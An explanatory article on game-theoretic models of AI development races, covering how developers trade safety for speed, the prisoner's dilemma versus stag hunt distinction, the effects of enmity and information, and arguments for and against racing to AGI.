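# Game-theoretic models of AI races when preferences change and rivals can cooperate

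## What a game-theoretic model of an AI race assumes

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use it to study price wars and auctions, and political scientists use it to study arms races. Over the past decade, researchers have produced a small literature applying it to AI development. In this literature, an AI race is a contest between developers (companies, or the states behind them) who can go faster by taking less care over safety, and who each lose something if a rival gets ahead. Researchers use the models to study when such developers will race and what would get them to slow down.

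Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the problem in a joint session at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the change right, but "that would require some coordination". Amodei expected AI that beats people at everything within perhaps one or two years, but said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline and wished they had five to ten. When the moderator pointed out that he could slow down, Amodei answered that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard to get. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that, on a different panel, Hassabis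 said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in.

Both men would have preferred slower AI development, but both companies kept going. This can happen without anyone lying or being confused. A model that explains it has to specify who is choosing, what their options are, what they want and what they expect of each other.

### Players, strategies, payoffs and beliefs

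A player is a decision-maker in a game, here an AI developer or a state. Choosing the players commits the modeller to a view of the problem. Amodei saw a foreign rival as the obstacle. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out. A model with two companies as players could easily give the opposite answer about the same conversation from a model with two governments.

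A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation that could arise in the game. If everyone moves once, at the same time, a strategy is just a choice. The two choices that matter here are racing, which means developing capabilities at full speed, and pacing, which means holding capabilities to the rate at which safety advances. Strategies can be more complex when players move more than once. For example, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which developers have three possible strategies. The first is to always follow safety precautions, the second is to always ignore them, and the third is to follow them in the first round and then copy what the rival did in the previous round.

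A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about, not just money. A player's material payoff is what it gains in profit, power or survival, regardless of what it cares about. For a developer that cares a lot about not harming strangers, a very profitable disaster might have a high material payoff but a low overall payoff. For many purposes only the order of the payoffs matters, but their sizes also matter when a player is unsure what will happen and has to weigh one outcome against another.

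The model represents that uncertainty as beliefs. A belief is the probability a player assigns to something it doesn't know, such as whether its rival will race or whether the technology will go badly wrong.

A strategy is dominant if it does better for a player than any alternative, whatever the others do. A player with a dominant strategy can therefore choose it without any beliefs about its rival. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. An equilibrium can be bad for the players. A game can also have several equilibria, and the definition provides no way to choose among them.

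### Five games for two players

Take two identical developers who each choose once between racing and pacing. Four payoffs describe the whole situation, and they have traditional names:

- T, the temptation, goes to a player who races while its rival paces.
- R, the reward, goes to each player when both pace.
- P, the punishment, goes to each player when both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who paces while its rival races.

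The order of these four numbers determines what kind of game it is.

In the prisoner's dilemma, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. If the rival paces, a player gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, the player gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is therefore dominant for both players, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pacing together.

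The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose T is 3, R is 4, P is 2 and S is 0. Pacing is better if the rival paces, because it yields 4 and racing yields 3, but racing is better if the rival races, because it yields 2 and pacing yields 0. Neither choice is therefore dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race.

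What a player should do in the stag hunt depends on what it believes. If p is the probability that the rival will pace, then the gain from pacing instead of racing is

p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P).

With the stag hunt's numbers, this comes to 3p − 2, which is positive only when p is above two thirds. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will pace will therefore race, even though it would most like both to pace. (There is a third equilibrium at the threshold, in which each player paces with probability two thirds.) With the prisoner's dilemma's numbers, the same expression comes to −(1 + p), which is negative for every p, so even a player that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing. Reassurance can therefore lead both players to pace in a stag hunt, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

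Swapping two payoffs at a time gives the other three games. The table lists the equilibria in which nobody randomises.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Order | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T > R > P > S | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | R > T > P > S | Both pace, or both race |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | T > R > S > P | One races and the other paces |
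| Deadlock | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | T > P > R > S | Both race |
| Harmony | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | R > T > S > P | Both pace |

In chicken, a mutual race is the worst outcome for both players, so each wants to race if and only if the other gives way. The players then have to settle who gives way. In deadlock, both players race, but there is no dilemma to solve because both prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. A developer might have these preferences if it thinks the danger is negligible and the benefits of early AI are huge. In harmony, the opposite case, pacing is the dominant strategy, so neither player needs persuading.

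Transformer's report calls Hassabis and Amodei's situation a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes their Davos remarks to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down but only if its rivals do, which is the stag hunt's pattern. The remarks fit both games. Someone who would advocate a pause that everybody joins prefers R to P, and that preference holds in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken and harmony. To tell the first two apart, one would have to know whether he would still want to pause once his rivals had really stopped (whether R beats T), and nobody on stage asked that. Amodei's insistence on enforcement slightly favours the prisoner's dilemma, where promises wouldn't hold without it, but a player in a stag hunt who can't see what its rival is doing would ask for much the same thing.

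### Why a shared disaster matters

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's equal loss. People often talk about AI races as if they were zero-sum, which would be reasonable if the technology carried no danger.

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 10. At equal speeds they split it 5 and 5. If one races while the other paces, the racer gets 8 and the other gets 2. The payoffs always add up to 10, so whatever one developer gains, the other loses. (Subtracting 5 from each payoff makes the game zero-sum.) Racing is the dominant strategy, and the two have nothing to negotiate about, because no outcome is better for both than any other.

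Now suppose that if either developer races, there is a probability q of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. R is still 5, since neither developer races, but T falls to 8(1 − q), P to 5(1 − q) and S to 2(1 − q). The total is 10 if both pace and 10(1 − q) otherwise. The developers still compete over how to split the market, but they now share an interest in avoiding the disaster, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

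The value of q determines which game the developers are in. At q = 0.2, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 6.4, 5, 4 and 1.6, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At q = 0.5, they are 4, 5, 2.5 and 1, which is a stag hunt. The game changes at q = 3/8, where 8(1 − q) falls to 5 and racing against a restrained rival no longer gives a higher payoff than mutual restraint. So a more dangerous technology can make restraint easier to sustain, provided that each developer trusts the other to hold back.

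Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar division in a richer model, where two firms develop continuously and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. When the risk is low relative to the profits from scaling up, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high relative to those profits, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the danger depends only on the technology of whichever firm is ahead. The made-up example makes the same assumption, so a developer who paces alone faces the same risk as if it had raced too, but gets less of the market. S is therefore always below P, and chicken cannot arise unless the second racer adds a lot of danger of its own.

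Han and colleagues instead assume in their baseline model that a setback hits only the developer who cut corners, and wipes out only that developer's gains. The race is still not zero-sum, because a setback destroys value, but a rival's carelessness can hurt a careful developer only by making it lose the race. They report that spreading the damage to the other participants leaves their results unchanged. They also find that when the prize is close and unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, private incentives conflict with the common good only if the probability of a setback is between about 0.33 and 0.78. Below that range racing is better for everyone, and above it developers choose safety on their own.

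### With and without binding agreements

Amodei's complaint was about enforcement, which also distinguishes the two branches of game theory. Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements, meaning agreements that an outside party or mechanism enforces, and non-cooperative game theory assumes that they cannot.

Players in a non-cooperative game can cooperate, despite the name. They do so only when each finds it worthwhile given what the others are doing, so any deal has to be self-enforcing. When both developers pace in the stag hunt, they are cooperating in this way, without a contract. The copying strategy in Han and colleagues' model could also lead to cooperation, since a developer who expects its rival to answer carelessness with carelessness has a reason to stay careful.

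Cooperative theory assumes that players will keep their word and is about which coalitions form. A coalition is a group of players who act as one and divide the result. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two developers who pace get 6 between them, while each could have secured 1 by racing on its own. If they can pay each other, they bargain over how to divide the surplus of 4.

One can also write enforcement into a non-cooperative game by changing the payoffs. Suppose that an outside authority reliably detects racing and fines the racer an amount f. In the prisoner's dilemma, T drops to 5 − f and P to 1 − f, while R and S stay at 3 and 0. A fine above 2 makes pacing dominant, and the game becomes harmony. A fine below 1 leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. With a fine between 1 and 2, racing alone still beats mutual pacing, but a mutual race is now the worst outcome for both, so the game becomes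 chicken. Such a fine may therefore leave the players fighting over who must hold back. A government might collect the fine from two companies in its own country, but it is hard to imagine who would collect it from the United States and China, the pair Amodei had in mind.

### What the simple games take for granted

The five games in the table assume that rivals cannot make enforceable deals. They also make three other assumptions, which are just as open to doubt.

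Each player moves once, without seeing the other's move. This is also true of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the usual starting point for this literature. Actual developers make decisions month after month and watch each other's releases, so they have a chance to reward restraint and respond to a breach. How good that chance is depends on how quickly they find out what the others have done.

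The model assumes that preferences stay fixed, so the payoffs in the table don't change, whatever the players experience. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by September 2026 the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace of development. Their leaders may have come to want different things. They may instead have wanted the same things but come to think the danger was greater, or the available outcomes may have changed. A model with fixed payoffs can't represent the first of these explanations.

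Finally, the model assumes that each developer knows its own payoffs and its rival's. In practice, Hassabis and Amodei could not agree on how many years remained, and no one knows the true value of a quantity like q. In the earlier example of a market worth 10, one optimist is enough to start a race. Suppose one developer puts the chance of disaster at 0.2 and the other puts it at 0.5. The optimist sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. The pessimist sees a stag hunt and would pace if its rival did too, but if it knows the optimist's estimate, it expects the optimist to race. Pacing alone would give the pessimist 1 and racing would give it 2.5, so it races too, even though it thinks the race has an even chance of ruining them both.

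## One-shot races in which developers trade safety for speed

The examples so far gave each developer two options and fixed the chance of disaster at q whenever anyone raced. A real developer can give up a little care or a lot, and the danger depends on how much. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-shot race, in which each team moves only once and chooses how careful to be.

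### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams never finish, so their carelessness does no harm.

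The number µ measures how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, that point will rarely make up for a lack of skill. If µ is 0.1, skill hardly matters and the most reckless team will usually win.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and they leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

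They then solve the race three times, changing only what the teams know about capability.

### When no team knows anyone's capability

In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. An organisation knew what people and money it had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work, so it couldn't tell how far its resources would take it.

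All the teams are then in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- The cut helps when it turns a loss into a win. It adds ε/µ to the team's chance of winning. The rival it overtakes was equally careful, so the team now gets s on average where it would have got s(1 − e), a gain of se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
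- The cut hurts when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, because its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so

s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.

Safety rises with the importance of skill (µ), because cutting corners then helps a team less. It falls as losing becomes worse for a team (e). It also falls as the number of teams (n) grows, because a team with many rivals seldom wins and so seldom suffers from its own carelessness.

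With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, the disaster probability is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose total safety, each would expect 0.5. But a team that expects its rival to choose total safety does best by cutting its own safety to about 0.82. It then wins two-thirds of races and expects 0.54, while its rival expects 0.33. Mutual total safety is therefore not an equilibrium, just as mutual pacing is not one in the prisoner's dilemma. With five teams and the same µ and e, the disaster probability rises to 80%.

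### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability x can choose its safety level based on x, so its strategy is now a rule s(x). Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which every team follows the same rule and more capable teams score higher, so the most capable team always wins.

With two teams, a team of capability x wins if its rival's capability is lower, which has probability x/µ. That is how often a cut in safety hurts it. How often the cut helps depends on how tightly the scores are bunched. If s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability, then one extra unit of capability raises the score by only 1 − s′(x). A cut of ε therefore overtakes every rival who is more capable by up to ε/(1 − s′(x)). Balancing the gain against the loss gives

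e·s(x)/(1 − s′(x)) = x,

and the solution is s(x) = x/(1 + e). For n teams it is s(x) = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

Weak teams are the least careful in this equilibrium, because they expect to lose and their own recklessness harms them only if they win. Strong teams still give up some safety, because a slightly weaker and more reckless team may be close behind. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, a team in the middle of the capability range chooses a safety of 0.25. Even the most capable team chooses only 0.5, the level every team chose when none had any information about capabilities. The winner is the more capable of two randomly drawn teams, so its capability averages two thirds and its safety averages one third. The disaster probability is therefore 67%.

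### When everyone knows everyone's capability

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, so overtaking is worthwhile when s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up to try to overtake it. It chooses s = Δ/e, which is close to zero when the teams are nearly level and reaches total safety when the gap is at least e. With two teams and µ = 1, the gap averages one third, so at e = 1 the leader's safety also averages one third and the disaster probability is again 67%.

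### What halving enmity does

For two teams with µ = 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − 1/(2e) with no information (or zero if e is 0.5 or less), 1 − 2/(3(1 + e)) with private information, and e − e²/3 with public information.

| Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

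Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the danger in the no-information race, but reduces the danger by only about a sixth when teams know only their own capability and by about three eighths when they know everyone's.

With no information, safety is inversely proportional to enmity, so halving enmity doubles safety from 0.5 to 1. This removes the danger entirely only because of the particular numbers used. If µ were 0.5, halving enmity would cut the probability of disaster from 75% to 50%.

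With private information, each team's safety equals its capability divided by 1 + e, where e is enmity. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises every team's safety by a third, and the winner's average safety rises from 33% to 44%. As enmity approaches zero, the risk falls only to one third, because even slight enmity makes the weakest teams cut corners, since they almost never win. Teams just above them must then cut corners too or lose to someone less careful, so corner-cutting spreads to more capable teams.

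With public information, the leader's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 100%. As in the no-information case, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety for any given gap, unless it reaches that maximum first. In a quarter of races the gap is at least 0.5, which makes a leader with enmity of 0.5 completely safe, so the remaining danger is in the closer races. Because of the maximum, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's average safety from 33% to 58% rather than doubling it to 67%.

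No one has measured µ or e for actual developers, and the exact percentages depend on the assumption that all capabilities between 0 and µ are equally likely. Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, whatever the value of µ. The model doesn't explain how enmity might fall, because it only compares races that start with different values of e. It could fall because teams come to mind each other's success less, which is a preference change, or because the winner shares enough to make losing less bad. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

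### Whether it is dangerous to know where rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the no-information race is never more dangerous than the other two, whatever the values of n, µ and e. They call the danger that information can add an information hazard, meaning harm from the spread of true information.

Whether teams are safer knowing only their own capability or everyone's depends on their enmity, e, and on µ. At the lower enmities in the table, public information is safer. At e = 1 the two are equally dangerous as long as µ is no more than 1, and above that public information is worse. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 10. If capabilities are private, only a team below 2 cuts corners, and it wins only if both are below 2, a 4% chance. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is within 1 point, a 19% chance. The overall disaster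 probabilities are about 1.3% and 10%. Public information is more dangerous here because two strong teams stop being careful once they learn how close they are.

The same logic complicates the case for having fewer competitors. Adding teams never makes the race safer with no information or public information, but it can with private information. In that case, at an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72% if µ is 1, but lowers it from 2% to 0.5% if µ is 6, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

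These results assume that the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. In their model, if k is capability minus safety, state i beats state j with probability

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, both teams are equally likely to win. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 65% chance of winning, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the two-team version of the 2013 model. A race might be indecisive if nobody knows which line of research will work, and decisive if the technology is a bigger version of an existing one.

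Emery-Xu and colleagues find that information about a rival leads both states to compete less if it reveals a wide gap, but to cut safety sharply in order to win if it reveals a narrow one. Which effect is larger depends on m. In their example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer below 6.

The case of two states that know they are exactly equal shows why. At a tie, a small cut in safety of ε raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4, and a win is worth se, as before. The cut also lowers the state's expected payoff by ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(me), capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, the probability of disaster in a tied race is therefore 89% if m is 20, 63% if m is 6 and zero if m is 2. A narrow gap is much less dangerous when m is low and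 luck matters more, because cutting safety then does less to raise a state's chance of winning. States with private information respond less to a fall in m, because they never know whether they are in a close race, and those that suspect they are weak keep taking risks.

This weakens the case for secrecy, but it doesn't justify openness in every race. For a perfectly decisive race with the exact values in the example, the 2013 formulas put the risk at about 49% whether information is private or public. At higher values of µ the choice matters a lot, as the case of µ = 10 showed. Having no information also remains at least as safe as having private information at every level of decisiveness.

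*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. It finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if the two sides are only moderately adversarial or the laggard isn't very capable. But when enmity is high, a larger gap between the rivals raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their own results with four historical cases, one for each combination of information and gap:

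- The missile race of the late 1950s stands for private information and a wide gap. Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production without showing the missiles, the US Air Force privately concluded that it was far behind, and the United States built as fast as it could. In 1961 it turned out to have 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.
- The space race stands for public information and a narrow gap. Everyone could see Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months.
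- South Africa's secret nuclear programme stands for private information and a narrow gap, and it provoked no race.
- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty stands for public information and a wide gap. Most states know they could not catch up with the nuclear powers, and they don't try.

The cases make the mechanisms easier to picture, but they are weak evidence for the model because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked each one to illustrate a mechanism. The cases mostly show how fast states built, whereas the model is about how much safety they gave up. In the missile race, Americans wrongly believed the Soviets were ahead, so that case is about the danger of a mistaken belief.

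The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, since a race may involve many risky tests by both sides. If the winner's safety has weight γ and the loser's has weight 1 − γ, then in the two-team race with no information and a certain winner, s becomes

µ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(2e).

If both weights are a half and µ = 1, the disaster probability rises from 50% to 75% at an enmity of 1, and from zero to 25% at an enmity of 0.5. Friendlier teams are still safer, but halving enmity no longer removes the danger. The risk is higher because part of a team's care now helps only when its rival wins, and a team that dislikes its rival's success values that less.

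### Racing when the prize has negative value

In the 2013 model, building the AI can never be worse for a team than doing nothing, because the lowest payoff is 0, which everyone gets in a disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, allows for the possibility that building it is worse than doing nothing. Firms in this model race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning systems that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm splits limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to get there first, while spending on safety makes what the paper calls doom less likely but delays arrival.

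In this model, if more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom.

A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that does it, but the firms race anyway. Each firm races because the others do, Dziuda says in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

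A simplified example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, and every firm loses 20 if doom occurs. If the probability of doom is 0.2, the winner expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Suppose more firms then enter, each puts less into safety, and the probability of doom rises to 0.4. The winner now expects 6 − 8 = −2, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI at that risk. A firm that loses the race expects −8, because it bears the same risk of doom with no chance of the prize. If one rival is certain to race, a firm with an even chance of beating it expects −5 by racing and −8 by staying out. It therefore races, and both firms do worse than the 0 they would get if neither built AGI.

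This example is a stag hunt, since each firm would stay out if its rival did. The race persists only because each firm expects the other to go ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a continuous-time model of investment and concludes, more harshly, that racing is the only rational strategy under some conditions, however large the shared catastrophe. Under these conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", firms invest as fast as they can despite expecting to lose by it. The conclusion holds for a firm that is sure its rival will go ahead, because the rival would then expose it to the catastrophe whether or not it raced too, but it doesn't follow for a firm that thinks its rival might stop, which can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case.

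Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the probability of doom once AGI arrives changes sign at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend on safety as well as speed. A tax on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

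A different kind of model leads to a similar but less clear-cut result about the number of firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, doesn't divide a fixed pool. Each lab has its own computing power and chooses once what share of it to spend on making AI more capable. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

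where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Labs under a common rule would accept the month if it reduced the hazard by at least r.

The threshold is higher in a race for two reasons. Each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it creates, which turns r into Nr. A head start also lowers the other labs' odds of winning, which benefits the lab but not the industry, and this adds the κ term. For three labs in Gan's main scenario, the racing threshold is 8.3% a month and the common one is 0.25%. In that scenario, two labs devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe, three devote 50% and face 75%, and four devote 95% and face 81%. Halving κ for three labs cuts the probability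 from 75% to 49%, which fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that less decisive races are safer.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three racing labs would choose to spend 50%. The effect of extra labs also depends on the assumption that each lab carries an equal share of a fixed industry hazard. If every new lab instead adds a full hazard of its own, labs may spend less on capability research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, but he notes that this numerical result might not hold in general.

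### What a single move leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues justify their equilibrium by imagining that each team repeatedly lowers its safety a little in response to the others doing the same. But each team moves only once in their model, so this downward spiral can't occur in it. The model also rules out other responses that would be possible if teams could observe and answer each other, such as raising safety a little and waiting to see whether the others follow, or threatening to match any cut.

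*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the highest growth. In Root's models, adding repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

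Teams also cannot learn anything in a one-shot race. Chance sets each team's capability once, everyone already knows how the danger depends on safety, and teams learn nothing from each other's near misses. This leaves out a reason to go slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when competing firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. It finds that a first-mover advantage can make them deploy too early, but that they may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments for free. Fewer firms can then enter than would maximise their joint profit.

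Finally, the teams can't make deals, even though a binding agreement on total safety would double both teams' expected payoffs in the two-team race with no information and an enmity of 1. The model can represent mergers and shared prizes only by starting with a different number of teams (n) or level of enmity (e). UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. The competitors have to see that commitment before they choose their own speed, so the game needs at least two moves.

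## When a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is not

Some of the one-shot races above were prisoner's dilemmas and others were stag hunts. The difference affects whether the United States and China could agree to pause work on AGI, or on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in almost every economically relevant field. In a stag hunt, trust would be enough to sustain the agreement, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone would have to enforce it.

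### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a forecast of the next decade of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". They reconstruct the argument that he and others make from four premises:

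1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while its rivals don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or is likely to start.

Advocates of racing often add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so it's better to have it early. Many also think safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work, in which case going slowly would delay safety research too.

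The four premises give a country a good reason to race against a rival that is racing, because coming second would be terrible. This makes P greater than S, but that is true in a stag hunt too. A prisoner's dilemma also requires T to be greater than R, meaning that a country does better by racing alone than if both sides stopped. Fear of the rival's AGI doesn't establish this, because a rival that has stopped isn't building any. The argument needs a fifth premise, that AGI is worth the danger of building it.

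The fourth premise makes the gap easy to miss. If China will race whatever the United States does, nobody needs to compare T with R. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites an article from the American Enterprise Institute think tank warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The warning may well be right, but stopping alone is a mistake in a stag hunt too.

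### How dangerous AGI has to be

A small model shows what the fifth premise requires. Suppose that a mutual pause is worth 0 to each side. Building AGI first is worth W if it works, and seeing the rival do so is worth −L. With probability q, the AI goes wrong and everyone gets −D, an outcome that people in this debate call doom. If both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI can cause doom. The payoffs are then

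- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- R = 0
- P = (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD
- S = −(1 − q)L − qD.

Racing alone beats a mutual pause only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means that

q < W/(W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. (If losing is less bad than winning is good, then at very low q both sides prefer a mutual race, and the game is a deadlock.) The threshold is 50% if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

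People who agree about the danger can still disagree about which game the race is, because they value the outcomes differently. An ageing leader who hopes that AGI will cure the diseases of old age might put W close to D. Someone concerned mainly with what future generations would lose through extinction might put D far higher, although they would also have to consider how much good the winner could do for those generations.

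L, the harm from losing the race, is the main reason given for racing, but it doesn't appear in the threshold and so has no effect here on whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It does affect how much trust a pause requires. Let W be 1, D be 9 and q be 20%, which is well above the threshold for a stag hunt. If L is 1, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If L is 5, it needs to be 71% sure. A pause also requires a lot of trust when q is only just above the threshold. At q = 11% and L = 1, a country needs to be 90% sure. Two countries could therefore both be right that they are in a stag hunt and still race, because neither trusts the other enough to pause.

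### What a pause is worth and whose AI can cause doom

A pause that lasted forever might be worth about 0, but a real one would probably postpone the race. Suppose the two sides pause until they know how to build AGI safely and then compete on equal terms. Each has an even chance of getting W or −L, so the pause is worth (W − L)/2, and the threshold becomes

(W + L)/(2(W + D)).

If D is 9 times W, this is 5% when L is zero, 10% when L equals W, and 20% when L is 3 times W. The fear of losing matters because a country that pauses may still lose later, and it can avoid that by racing while its rival pauses.

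The pause in this example also removes all the danger. If AGI would still carry a 5% chance of doom after the pause, the threshold rises from 10% to 14.5% (with L equal to W). If the pause made AGI no safer, a mutual pause would be worth exactly as much as a mutual race, and racing would be the dominant strategy for any q short of certain doom. The case for racing is therefore much stronger if safety researchers need more advanced systems to make progress, because a pause would then add little safety.

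The other questionable assumption is that the loser's AI is harmless. Suppose instead that the loser also finishes its AI, which has the same independent chance q of going wrong and causing doom. If D is 9 times W and L equals W, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma when q is below 10%, but it is a stag hunt only when q is between 10% and about 11%. Above that, pausing is better even if the rival races, so the game is harmony. If the loser's AI would cause doom only half the times it went wrong, harmony would begin at about 22%.

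Whether the winner could stop the loser's AI depends on how dominant the winner would be. Someone who expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage can reasonably ignore the loser's AI, but anyone who doubts this has to worry about it. Both the size of the prize and the danger of a second racer therefore depend on the second premise.

### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that the two sides are level. In their preprint, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause. Four variables describe their situation:

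- The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the frontrunner is.
- The winner's advantage, w, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − w.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the state that is behind wins anyway.

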